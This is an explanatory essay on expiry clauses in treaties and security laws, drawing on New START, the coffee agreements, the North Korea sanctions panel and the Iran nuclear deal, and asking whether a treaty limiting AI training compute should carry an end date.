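# Expiry clauses in arms control and national security law, and whether an AI compute threshold should have one

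## What an expiry clause does and what ends when it runs out

An expiry clause ends a treaty, a law or a single rule on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. Legislators often call it a sunset clause. Governments have put expiry clauses in arms control treaties and surveillance laws, and anyone who drafts a treaty limiting the computing power used to train AI systems will have to decide whether to include one. That decision depends on whether the parties would negotiate a better limit before the date arrives or let it pass and be left with none.

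A lapse occurs when a rule ends because its date has passed, with no renewal or replacement in force. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear arms, expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and no successor was ready. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, an American surveillance power, reached its expiry date on 12 June 2026 without a renewal. The fallback is whatever applies after a lapse, whether an older rule, a weaker one or nothing.

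### A limit written as a number

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which an AI system falls under a duty or a ban. Training computation is measured by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. Suppose a treaty sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second (a round figure chosen to simplify the arithmetic) would need 10^11 seconds to reach it, or a little over three thousand years. Ten thousand such chips would need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A threshold this high would therefore apply to large industrial projects but not to most university laboratories.

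The threshold measures the computation used in training, but the parties presumably care about what the trained system can do. Suppose, for illustration, that methods improve so that each year a developer needs half as much computation for the same result. After three years, a developer could train a system that originally took 10^26 FLOP, which the parties meant to catch, with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, an eighth of the permitted amount. The threshold can also prove too low, if systems just above it turn out to be harmless and the parties are wasting their inspectors on them. A cap on warheads goes out of date more slowly. New START's limit of 1,550 meant much the same when the treaty ended in 2026 as when the cap took effect in 2018.

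That is the reason for putting the figure in an annex, which holds a treaty's technical detail and which the parties can revise by a lighter procedure than the main text. New START, between the United States and Russia, put its central numbers in Article II of the main text. Under Article XV, an amendment takes effect by the same procedure as the treaty itself, so both countries would have to ratify a change to those numbers.

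Ordinary amendment of a treaty with many parties can also leave them bound by different thresholds. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules for how treaties begin, change and end. Its Article 40 gives every party a right to help negotiate an amendment but binds only those that accept the result (FCDO, 1980). If the threshold were lowered from 10^26 to 10^25 this way, some states would be bound by the new number while others kept the old one. For a limit meant to restrain rivals, that is close to having no common limit. An annex procedure in which, say, a two-thirds vote binds everyone would avoid the split, but each party would have to accept in advance that the others might change the threshold against its wishes.

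### How expiry differs from withdrawal, suspension and breach

An expiry clause ends an obligation for every party on a set date, without anyone having to decide to end it. Withdrawal, suspension and breach all require a government to act, but under an expiry clause governments must act to keep the treaty in force. Much of the argument over end dates is about this difference, because divided governments and legislatures find it easiest to do nothing.

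Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*, a survey of how states adjust or leave their treaty commitments, classes limited duration as a collective device and withdrawal as a unilateral one. When a state withdraws from a treaty with many parties, the treaty generally stays in force for the rest, but a treaty with only two parties ends. New START had an expiry date and also let either government withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. The withdrawing government had to say which events it meant. Neither government withdrew, and the treaty expired on schedule.

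Withdrawal and expiry also differ in how much warning they give. A withdrawal can surprise the other parties, and the notice period gives them time to respond. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how states might leave an AI treaty, uses figures from Epoch AI, a research institute, to put the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at around four months. A notice period of that length would be at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study by Koremenos and Nau, so most treaties with such clauses allow more. An end date gives everyone years of warning. Negotiators know when they have to finish, but developers also know when to have new facilities ready. The 2026 paper describes the risk that developers who feel sure the parties will not renew could spend the remaining time preparing to speed up.

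Suspending a treaty leaves its parties with a duty that expiry does not. Article 57 of the Vienna Convention allows suspension if the treaty's own terms provide for it or all the parties agree. The parties need not perform the treaty while it is suspended, but Article 72 forbids acts "tending to obstruct the resumption" of the treaty. A state that removed monitoring equipment from its data centres during an agreed suspension would struggle to reconcile that with Article 72. After expiry, the state would have no such duty and could scrap the equipment the next day.

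A breach, by contrast, only gives the other parties grounds to terminate or suspend the treaty. Under Article 60, the breach must be material, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the convention, explained in its commentary (reprinted in the United Nations conference records) that even a serious breach does not end a treaty automatically, and that a state cannot simply allege a violation and declare the treaty over.

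The commission made special provision for disarmament treaties. If one party cheats, another cannot rearm in response without also breaking its promise to everyone else. So where a material breach radically changes every party's position, Article 60 lets any other party suspend the treaty for itself. A treaty limiting compute looks like one of these, since one state's oversized training run would weaken every other state's reason for restraint.

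### What the Vienna Convention leaves standing

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can end according to its own provisions, or at any time if all the parties consent. A treaty with an expiry date can therefore end on that date without anyone having to vote, give notice or go to court.

Under Article 70, termination releases the parties from any obligation to perform the treaty further, but it does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation that they created by carrying out the treaty before it ended. If a treaty with a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP ends on 31 December 2030, a state that trains a system with 10^27 FLOP in November 2030 has broken it, and the other parties keep their claims against that state into 2031. A state that starts the same run on 1 January 2031 has not broken the treaty, because the ceiling no longer applies.

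Article 43 preserves any duty that a state would owe independently of the treaty, such as a duty in a convention that restates long-standing customary law. But neither customary law nor any other part of international law currently limits the computation used to train an AI system, so states would have no such duty left once a treaty's compute threshold expired.

The rights that Article 70 protects also belong to states. The commission remarked that the provision has nothing to do with the "vested interests" of individuals, as cited in an analysis on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog. A company that held a permit for a long training run could not rely on Article 70 to finish the run on the permit's terms. Drafters who want to allow this have to write a run-off clause, which keeps orders or permissions already issued valid until their own end dates after the parent law has lapsed.

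The parties can set different terms, because Article 70 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides or the parties otherwise agree". They can also add a survival clause, which keeps chosen obligations in force after the rest of the treaty ends.

Investment lawyers use the term "sunset clause" for a survival clause, which is confusing. Such a clause continues to protect investments made during a treaty's lifetime for a further period after the treaty ends (Letizia, 2022, *The EU Termination Agreement and Sunset Clauses*). Helfer gives the usual periods as ten, fifteen or twenty years. The Energy Charter Treaty, a multilateral agreement on energy trade and investment, has a twenty-year clause. Kouroutakis (2022), in *Sunset Clauses in International Law and their Consequences for EU Law*, a study for the European Parliament, objects that such clauses burden future policymakers disproportionately.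 A reader who searches for "sunset clause" will find work on both rules that end on a set date and protections that continue after a treaty ends. Here "expiry clause" always means a clause that ends a rule on a set date.

### The treaty, the number and the power to inspect

The effect of an expiry date depends on what it applies to. If it applies to the whole treaty, the limit ends together with the verification, meaning the inspections, data exchanges and notifications the parties use to check each other's compliance. New START established the right to inspect bases (Article XI), the shared database (Article VII), the promise not to hide weapons from the other side's satellites and sensors (Article X), and the joint commission in which the two governments settled disputes (Article XII). None of these had a legal basis outside the treaty.

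If only the compute threshold in the treaty's annex expires, the treaty stays in force, inspectors can still visit, and the parties can still meet in its forum. But a duty to report "training runs above the figure in the annex" makes little sense once the annex contains no figure. One party will argue that the duty now covers no training runs, and another may argue that it covers all of them. The drafters have to specify in advance whether the old threshold applies until a new one replaces it.

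The authority to inspect can also expire while the limit remains in force. Countries can then check compliance only with their own satellites and intelligence services. This could happen even if the treaty has no end date, because inspectors will usually also need permission under national law to enter a private data centre, and the legislature may have put an end date on that permission. The lapse of Section 702 is a closer parallel here than the lapse of a treaty would be, because Section 702 was a power to gather information rather than a limit on what anyone may do.

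### The main forms of duration clause

Drafters have a handful of standard patterns to choose from:

- A fixed term ends the treaty after a stated number of years or on a stated date; the International Law Commission found periods of one to twelve years usual and a few as long as ninety-nine.
- A fixed term with a capped extension lets the parties add time up to a ceiling, as in New START, which ran for ten years and allowed an extension of no more than five.
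- Tacit renewal continues the treaty automatically for a further term unless a party objects by a set date, normally six months before the term runs out.
- Extension by conference brings the parties together at the end of the term to vote on whether to continue, an arrangement that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes as possibly "a simple solution".
- Unlimited duration with withdrawal sets no end date and lets a party leave, usually after a period of notice.

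The commission found in the 1960s that treaties that simply ended after a fixed term were already the less common kind. More often, states agreed on a first period of five or ten years, after which the treaty continued with a right to leave.

Proposals for AI treaties do not follow one pattern. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full draft treaty, has unlimited duration and strongly discourages withdrawal. A state that withdraws gives up its right to AI infrastructure, and the remaining parties may take protective action against it if it engages in dangerous AI activities. According to the commentary, these terms go beyond what the drafters readily found in past withdrawal clauses. An end date would make no sense under the treaty's premise that no state, inside or outside it, can be allowed to build a superintelligence.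 An end date seems more natural to someone who regards the threshold as a provisional guess, to be replaced once people know more.

### Where the disagreements lie

An old argument for end dates is that a party with the power to end a treaty can also press the other side to revise it. The commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) makes this point and notes that most modern treaties are short-term, renewable or terminable on notice. A treaty without such an exit offers little leverage. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention does let a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one the parties did not foresee, and everyone who signs a compute limit will foresee better training methods. The commission did not claim that pressure produces a new agreement. It may produce only a stopgap extension, which renews the treaty briefly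 on unchanged terms to allow time for negotiation, or it may produce nothing. The record of arms control and security law can help show which outcome is most likely.

People also disagree about how much harm a lapse does. The harm may be small for a while if both sides keep behaving as they did before. But if inspections stop and each side has to guess what the other is doing, the harm starts at once, even before anyone exceeds the old limit.

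An AI compute threshold may also be a bad rule by the time it expires. An outdated threshold can reassure governments while dangerous systems fall below it, and Helfer notes that violations become more likely when the burdens of complying with a treaty outweigh its benefits. But even an outdated threshold may keep inspectors employed, reports coming in and negotiators meeting, which the parties would need to agree on a better number. People who think mainly about these institutions will therefore tend to be less willing to let the threshold expire on schedule than people who think mainly about the figure.

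Drafters might avoid the choice by pairing a firm deadline with a fallback that keeps some limit in force. But a deadline gives governments a reason to negotiate only if they dislike what happens when they miss it, so a fallback that everyone can accept removes much of that reason.

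## The view that an end date forces renegotiation

Governments that like a treaty's terms have little reason to reopen them while the treaty stays in force. On this view, an expiry clause brings all parties back to negotiate because it ends those terms on a known date. The American case for replacing New START rather than extending it was a version of this argument. Much of the theory and evidence behind the argument comes from Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, who asks why states that want to cooperate for a long time so often sign agreements that end.

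### Sharing gains that nobody can predict

Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, considers states that expect to gain from an agreement but do not know how the gains will be divided. A government that signs without an end date risks being stuck with the smaller share permanently, so it may refuse to sign. A fixed term limits that loss. The parties learn who is gaining while the agreement runs, and they can use that knowledge to negotiate a new division when it ends. A party that has fallen behind also has less reason to withdraw early, because it can seek better terms at the end.

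A short term can therefore make a promise more believable, as Koremenos argued in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019). She was responding to Julian Nyarko, who had found that American treaties last longer than executive agreements (the less formal agreements that presidents also make) and took this as a sign of firmer commitment. Koremenos replied that an agreement that ends on its planned date has not failed, just as a medical treatment has not failed when it stops because the broken limb has healed. She would judge reliability by whether cooperation continues, and it can continue through a series of short agreements.

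Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, predicts that states will choose a finite term more often when they are more uncertain about how an agreement will turn out or more averse to risk, and less often when renegotiation is more burdensome.

An example with invented numbers shows where the predictions come from. Two states will share a gain of 10 a year. Each has an even chance of ending up with 9 or with 1, so each expects 5. Suppose a government values a gain by its square root, so each extra unit matters less to it than the one before. The gamble is worth (√9 + √1)/2 = 2 to that government, as much as a certain gain of 4. It would give up as much as 1 a year for an arrangement that returned the two states to an even split. If the possible shares were 8 and 2, the gamble would be worth as much as a certain 4.5, and the government would give up only 0.5. A government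 indifferent to risk would give up nothing. If renegotiation took more than 1 a year from each state, neither would want it even in the riskier case.

The example assumes that the state with 9 will go back to 5. It has no reason to do so while the old agreement lasts, but it may when the agreement ends if both states would otherwise get nothing. So the insurance that a finite term offers depends on how bad a lapse would be for the party doing well.

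Learning does not always help, either. In Koremenos's model, the case for renegotiation is weaker when outcomes vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because the parties cannot tell how well it is working. Parties to a compute limit could go five years without a disaster and still not know whether the limit had prevented one. Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, model agreements that any party can leave at any moment and that favour one party, though nobody knows at first which. A party leaves once it is confident enough that the agreement favours the other side. What the parties learn can therefore end the agreement, sometimes earlier than would be best for them jointly. States in Koremenos's model learn the same kind of thing, but they can renegotiate the terms.

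### The coffee agreements

Koremenos's best-known case is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962. Ten developing countries earned more than half of their export income from coffee in 1962/63, according to Dubois's *The International Coffee Organization 1963-2013*, a history that the organization commissioned. The agreement was meant to steady the price by giving each exporting country a quota. It began with 32 exporting members, which accounted for about 95 per cent of world coffee exports, and 22 importing members, which helped police the quotas.

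The exporters were fighting over votes as well as sales. Under the *International Coffee Agreement, 1962*, they held 1,000 votes between them and divided most of these in proportion to their basic quotas, so a larger quota gave a country more say in later decisions. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African states, whose production was growing fast, wanted shares that could change. Koremenos thinks the dispute would have been intractable without an end date.

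The 1962 coffee agreement ran for five years, as Bilder recorded in *The International Coffee Agreement* (1963). That was short enough for African producers to accept a small quota while South American producers kept a large one. In *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* (2002), Koremenos treats the fixed term as a solution for states, which often expect their bargaining power to shift but cannot predict how. The end date also mattered to the United States, which disliked cartels but feared that falling coffee prices would wreck Latin American economies during the Cold War. Koremenos thinks Washington would quite likely have refused an agreement with no end date.

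The first renewal was consistent with the theory. The agreement was due to expire on 30 September 1968, and a World Bank report from the time describes its successor as already renegotiated. Members changed the quotas in 1968 and again in 1976 and 1983. Brazil stayed in even though it gave up about a fifth of its share of all export quotas. Koremenos puts that share at 39.2 per cent under the first agreement and 30.8 per cent under the one signed in 1983.

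A single reluctant country had less power here than it would in a treaty between two states. The 1962 agreement came into force once 26 exporting and 12 importing countries had joined, so the rest could go ahead without a holdout. In the organization's council, even a proposal that needed two-thirds of both the exporters' and the importers' votes could pass against one dissenter after repeated votes.

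The later history fits the theory less well. In 1973, shifts in supply and demand pushed prices up and the quota system collapsed. According to the International Coffee Organization's *Frequently Asked Questions*, members then extended the 1968 agreement with all its economic provisions deleted. The organization survived for a time without the quotas it had been set up to administer. In 1989 the members suspended quotas because they could not agree on how to distribute them, a dispute that periodic renegotiation is meant to settle. Prices dropped sharply and in 1992 reached their lowest level in twenty years, as Foli reported in *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability* (1995).

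Koremenos counts the end of the quotas as a success. In her account, prices had risen and steadied, the Latin American economies had diversified, the United States had won the Cold War, and nobody needed the cartel any longer. Her account is hard to reconcile with the organization's own explanation or with the fall in prices. Pichop and Kemegue (2005), in *International Coffee Agreement*, agree with her that the agreement adjusted to changes around it, but they conclude that it ultimately failed because its membership was incomplete and its members had conflicting aims. Under a series of end dates, states accepted new shares three times in about twenty years, but they did not do so a fourth time.

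### What the treaty sample can and cannot show

A single case may not be representative, so Koremenos built a random sample of agreements, using a method described in her working paper *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009). The United Nations Treaty Series, where governments register their agreements, held more than 50,000 texts at the time. She listed those under selected headings in economics, the environment, human rights and security, put them in random order and discarded those that did not qualify, such as agreements between one state and an international organization. Coders with nine months of training then answered more than 500 questions about each text, including questions on its duration, extension and renegotiation. At least two coders worked independently on each agreement, and they disagreed on about 4 per cent of the quantitative questions.

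A separate group judged what problems the states had been trying to solve. The separation matters because a coder who had just seen a five-year term might infer that the states had been uncertain. To mark an agreement as highly uncertain, the group had to argue that outside shocks could substantially change who gained from it, or that no one could know how it would work in practice. Agreements on coffee and sugar quotas met that standard. By 2019 the sample had grown to 234 agreements, made between 1925 and 2004, and 60 per cent of them involved this kind of uncertainty.

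The typical agreement in the sample has an end date. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's later book, reports that just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of economic ones have finite terms. Her 2005 article reports that all three predictions "strongly survive" a test on a random sample from the four fields. Of the agreements in the larger sample, 76 included the United States, and she found the same association among them. American executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to involve high uncertainty and to have an end date.

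These results cover only the agreements' original terms. An agreement counts as finite whether it expired with no replacement or led to a better successor. Koremenos says that many finite agreements had finite successors, but her 2019 essay gives no figure. To learn whether end dates produce new agreements, researchers would have to follow agreements past those dates, as those who count renegotiated investment treaties do.

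The percentages also depend on the counting rule. Koremenos counts an extended agreement once but treats a renegotiated one as new. The United States and Taiwan concluded four agreements on farm exports between 1957 and 1967, each with its own quantities and conditions. A relationship like that has four chances of entering a random sample, compared with one for a relationship governed by a single permanent treaty. The share of cooperative relationships with end dates is therefore probably lower than the share of agreements with them.

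The political scientists Mark Copelovitch and Tonya Putnam raise a different objection, that earlier agreements between the same states also affect the length of a new one. Two governments with a long record of dealing with each other bring habits and expectations to the next negotiation, whatever its subject. If some of them choose five-year terms because their last agreement had one, uncertainty explains less than Koremenos's results suggest. The coffee countries had concluded three one-year agreements before they tried a five-year one. States that limit AI training compute by treaty for the first time would have no such history, so they would need another reason to be confident that an expiring treaty will have a successor.

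### Getting to the first agreement sooner

End dates may also help states reach an initial agreement. Fearon (1998) observed in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to keep their promises but also more reason to hold out for good terms. Leaving aside any discount for the future, a concession worth 1 a year is worth 5 over a five-year treaty and 30 over a thirty-year treaty, so a government will endure a longer deadlock to win it in the longer treaty.

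Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, tested this on a random sample of agreements from different fields. Agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as agreements that had one or were otherwise short-term. The clause may not explain the whole difference, because negotiators choose the duration and may give end dates to subjects that are easier to agree on.

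"Delay" in this study means the length of the bargaining that led to the agreement. It does not include how long the parties later took to renew, or whether they renewed at all. Once renewals are counted, a treaty with an end date can take more bargaining time than a permanent one. Suppose a permanent treaty takes two years to negotiate and a five-year treaty takes one. Over twenty years the five-year treaty needs three renewals, and if each takes as long as the original negotiation, the parties spend four years bargaining instead of two. Renewals might go faster because negotiators start from an existing text, or slower because each side now knows which provisions hurt it.

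Bearce and colleagues argue that an end date shortens negotiations but may make the agreement less durable. That trade-off could be worthwhile for a compute treaty. Developers would keep building systems during the negotiations, and a five-year limit that takes effect next year may stop systems that a permanent limit would come too late to stop. This is a reason to put an end date in the first treaty, but it doesn't show whether a second treaty would follow.

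### When a deadline produces a deal

Suppose states A and B have a treaty that favors A, and B has proposed new terms. If each state's payoff is measured relative to the old treaty, keeping that treaty is worth zero to both.

| Outcome | State A | State B |
|---|---:|---:|
| The old terms continue | 0 | 0 |
| Both accept the new terms | −2 | +3 |
| The treaty lapses | −6 | −2 |

If the treaty has no end date, A refuses B's offer, because the offer is worth −2 to A and keeping the existing treaty is worth 0. If the treaty is about to expire and nobody can extend it, A signs, because having no treaty is worth −6. B signs as well, since it gets 3 from the new deal and −2 from having no treaty. B's offer is the same in both cases, and A accepts it in the second only because the end date has removed the outcome A liked best, which was keeping the existing treaty.

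A deadline forces a deal, then, if every party that has to consent would lose more from a lapse than from the terms on offer. (B meets the condition easily, since the new terms cost it nothing.)

If A has built up its own capacity and the other numbers stay the same, A would lose only 1 from a lapse instead of 6. A would still lose 2 under the new terms, so it lets the treaty expire. B loses 2 instead of gaining 3. The end date is as firm as before, and B wants a deal just as much.

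B could still save the treaty with a better offer. If B gives A 1.5 of its gain, A loses only 0.5 and B still gains 1.5, which both prefer to a lapse. But suppose A would gain 4 from a lapse, perhaps because it expects to win an open race. The new terms are worth only 1 to the two states together, so B would have to accept −3 for A to get 4. B would prefer a lapse, which leaves it at −2, so no division of the gains can satisfy both.

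In Koremenos's account of how the coffee quotas ended, the United States' position changed in a similar way to A's. The United States had tolerated a cartel because it feared what would happen to its neighbours without one. As that fear faded, it had less to lose from a lapse, and the exporters lost some of the leverage that had sustained the agreement.

Renegotiation becomes more likely to fail with each additional party that must consent. If ten parties each have a 90 per cent chance of preferring the new terms to a lapse, and their judgments are independent, the chance that all ten do is about 35 per cent. A legislature that must approve the treaty counts as another party, and its members may fear a lapse less than the diplomats do. Koremenos accepts that replacing an agreement generally gets harder as the number of parties grows. By her third prediction, this should make finite terms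 less attractive for large treaties.

The example also assumed that nobody could extend the old terms. If A can propose another year on the same terms, it will, because that is worth zero to A and the alternatives are worse. B prefers zero to −2, so it has reason to accept, and a year later the two states are in the same position. To force new terms, B has to convince A that B would rather let the agreement lapse than extend it again. That threat is easier to believe if a lapse would do B little harm, and more effective if it would do A a lot.

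Even when the condition holds, agreement may come very late. Simsek and Yildiz (2014), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, call agreement just before a deadline one of the most robust regularities in bargaining. In their model, the parties wait because each is optimistic about its future bargaining power, and they settle at the deadline because there is no later bargaining to be optimistic about. A coming election can cause a similar delay. Negotiators who settle in the last week before a treaty expires may leave their legislatures no time to ratify the new one, so the old limit can lapse even though the governments have agreed on its replacement.

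## The view that an end date invites a legal vacuum

People who distrust end dates expect that when a rule expires, somebody will refuse the new agreement needed to keep it. They also worry that a party will obey the rule until the end date while preparing to do what it forbids afterward. The UN's monitoring of sanctions on North Korea ended through such a refusal, and the second worry dominated the argument over the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

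### A veto over change becomes a veto over continuation

An end date on a UN Security Council measure changes which side has to win a vote. A resolution needs nine votes in favour from the Council's fifteen members and no vote against from any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). If a measure has no end date, a permanent member that wants to end it needs a new resolution, which any of the other four can veto. If the measure lasts only a year at a time, its supporters need a new resolution each year, and a single permanent member can end the measure by vetoing the renewal.

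The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the mandate of the Panel of Experts that monitored them had to be renewed every year. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, the panel dated from 2009 and had eight members appointed by the UN secretary-general. It reported twice a year on who was breaking the sanctions and how. For fourteen years the Council renewed the panel's mandate unanimously.

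The 2024 renewal text went through five drafts, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). China wanted fewer reports and wanted the Council's sanctions committee to endorse each one first. Russia proposed an expiry clause for the sanctions themselves, so that the Council would have to renew them every year too. Most members opposed these proposals. The United States, which drafted the text, offered smaller concessions: the panel's midterm report would become confidential, the committee would report to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90, and the Council would declare itself ready to review the sanctions by 30 April 2025. On 28 March thirteen members voted for the draft, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The panel's mandate ran out on 30 April 2024.

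So the deadline did win concessions, but Russia still preferred to let the mandate lapse. Its reasons are disputed. According to the United Nations' summary of the debate, *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel*, the American representative said that the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations. South Korea's representative linked the veto to North Korean munitions for the war in Ukraine and called it "almost comparable to destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". Russia's representative replied that the panel was biased and the sanctions had lost touch with reality.

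Russia was also using the panel's end date to bargain for an end date on all the sanctions. Had the others accepted its proposal, any permanent member could have ended the sanctions a year later by blocking their renewal. Malta's representative objected that the Council should keep arguments about the sanctions separate from the panel's renewal. That is hard when the renewal is a dissatisfied member's only chance to block something the others need.

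Russia and China wanted to ease the sanctions, and China circulated a draft to do so in October 2021, but they could not get it through the Council. Supporters of end dates will recognise their complaint. "Sanctions should not be set in stone or be indefinite," China's representative said. Without an end date, any permanent member that likes the existing terms can use its veto to keep them. The case against end dates is therefore strongest for people who think that losing the rule would be worse than being stuck with an outdated version of it.

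### What the lapse ended, and what replaced it

The Council lost its investigators when the panel closed, but every ban on trade with North Korea stayed in force and the Council's sanctions committee remained. Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, the panel's finance and economics expert from 2015 to 2019, said in 38 North's *Insights From the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea* (2024) that the veto did not directly change the sanctions but significantly weakened oversight of them.

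The panel had never been strong. It could publish only what all its experts accepted, so its Russian and Chinese members could block an investigation or weaken an assessment, according to 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024). The committee above it could act only if all fifteen Council members agreed, and in practice it did nothing about the panel's findings. The lapse therefore reduced the UN's documentation of violations more than its enforcement.

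In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the panel's work. Its first report, on North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, came out on 29 May 2025, thirteen months after the panel ended. Reports on cyber activity and on overseas labour followed in October 2025 and September 2026. At its previous pace, the panel would have published four or five reports in that time.

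The latest report, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work abroad in breach of the sanctions, most of them in China and Russia. It also estimates that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Some of them build military drones in Russian factories. The replacement may well be more candid than the old panel, which would have struggled to publish this because it needed the consent of a Russian and a Chinese expert.

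The MSMT has less authority than the UN panel. It relies on information from its member governments and on open sources, and all eleven members are Western states or their allies. Before the team existed, Aaron Arnold, a former panel member, predicted in RUSI's *US turns to allies to monitor North Korea sanctions* (2024) that non-Western countries would view monitoring outside the UN with suspicion. Some Council members seem to feel that the team lacks the standing of a body with a Council mandate, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). North Korea has called the labour report illegal, but this is weaker evidence because it also rejects the UN sanctions and would presumably have said the same about a panel report.

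The eleven governments don't treat their team as a full substitute either. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, which accompanied the labour report, they refer to a "monitoring gap" and ask the Council to bring the panel back at its old strength. The governments could fill part of that gap only because the sanctions had no end date. If Russia had won a requirement to renew the sanctions every year and then vetoed a renewal, the team would have had no UN sanctions left to monitor.

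### Complying and waiting

A state that wants to exceed a limit can break it or wait for it to end. Suppose the penalties for breaking the limit now would be a loss of 10 to the state, and each year of delay a loss of 2. If the limit ends in four years, waiting means a loss of only 8, so the state waits and then lawfully does what it wanted. If the limit has no end date, waiting achieves nothing, and the state has to accept the penalties or give up the plan. An end date can therefore improve compliance in a treaty's last years by removing the penalties for exceeding the limit afterwards. The state can also spend those years preparing, as developers might under a compute limit.

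Critics made this argument about the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the deal that Iran concluded in July 2015 with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Most of the limits concerned enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons need about 90 per cent. The deal and Resolution 2231, the Security Council resolution that endorsed it, set staggered end dates.

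| Date | What was to end |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | UN restrictions on conventional arms sales |
| October 2023 | UN restrictions on ballistic missile activity |
| October 2025 | Resolution 2231, with its procedure for restoring UN sanctions |
| January 2026 | The cap of 5,060 first-generation centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz |
| January 2031 | The 3.67 per cent limit on enrichment and the 300 kg limit on the stockpile |
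| January 2036 | Monitoring of key centrifuge parts |
| January 2041 | Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |

Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, told the US Congress in March 2015, during the talks, that "Iran could get to the bomb by keeping the deal". On this argument, Iran would use sanctions relief to strengthen its economy, develop better centrifuges within the permitted limits, and then build an enrichment industry so large that the last step to a weapon would be very short. No one could accuse it of a violation along the way. When President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, he called its sunset provisions "totally unacceptable".

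The deal's defenders pointed out that some commitments had no end date. Iran had promised never to seek nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty already forbade it to build them. A bomb would still be illegal in 2032, although a large enrichment programme no longer would be. The drafters had also made parts of the monitoring last longer than the limits, so that inspectors could watch what Iran did after the limits expired. President Obama argued in August 2015 that a later president would have better means of detecting a weapons programme and the same options for stopping it, including force.

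Much of this disagreement was about what Iran would have accepted instead. People who believed that more pressure would have produced permanent limits saw the end dates as an unnecessary concession. The defenders thought the realistic alternative was no limits at all, so they considered ten or fifteen years of restraint a gain even if Iran was only waiting for the limits to expire.

The argument that Iran would wait for the limits to expire was never tested, because Iran began openly exceeding them in 2019, the year after the American withdrawal. It went on to accumulate 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, when the 3.67 per cent limit should have held until 2031. But the expiry dates had already done some damage, since the American president cited them as a reason for leaving. If one party is convinced that another is only waiting, it may abandon an agreement years before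 its expiry date.

### Snapback and the dispute over 18 October 2025

The negotiators of the Iran deal also found a way to use the Security Council veto to protect a restriction. Resolution 2231 lifted the earlier UN sanctions on condition that Iran kept the deal, and it contained a procedure known as snapback. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. If the Council did not pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief within thirty days, the old sanctions returned automatically. Russia and China could not use a veto to keep the relief, because keeping it required a new resolution, and Britain or France could veto that resolution to bring the sanctions back.

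Snapback was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany started the thirty-day procedure on 28 August, about three weeks before it would have been too late to complete it. On 19 September the Council failed to pass a resolution that would have continued the sanctions relief, and a week later it rejected a proposal by Russia and China for six more months of talks. The sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. The approaching end date made the three governments act but did not lead to a new deal.

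Russia, China and Iran deny that any of this had legal effect. In a letter to the secretary-general circulated by the United Nations (2025), they argued that the three European states had no standing to use snapback because they had stopped performing their own commitments and had skipped the deal's dispute procedure. If they are right, the whole resolution expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, with the old sanctions still lifted. The opposing view, set out in Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), is that snapback was valid, so only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have expired. On that view, the sanctions bind every UN member, and the committee and expert panel that oversaw them exist again.

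When the Security Council resolution backing the nuclear deal reached its expiry date, Iran's foreign minister told the UN that all restrictions on the country's nuclear programme had lapsed and that Iran would stop carrying out its remaining commitments, Iran International reported. The deal's text had set several of those restrictions to run until 2031 or later.

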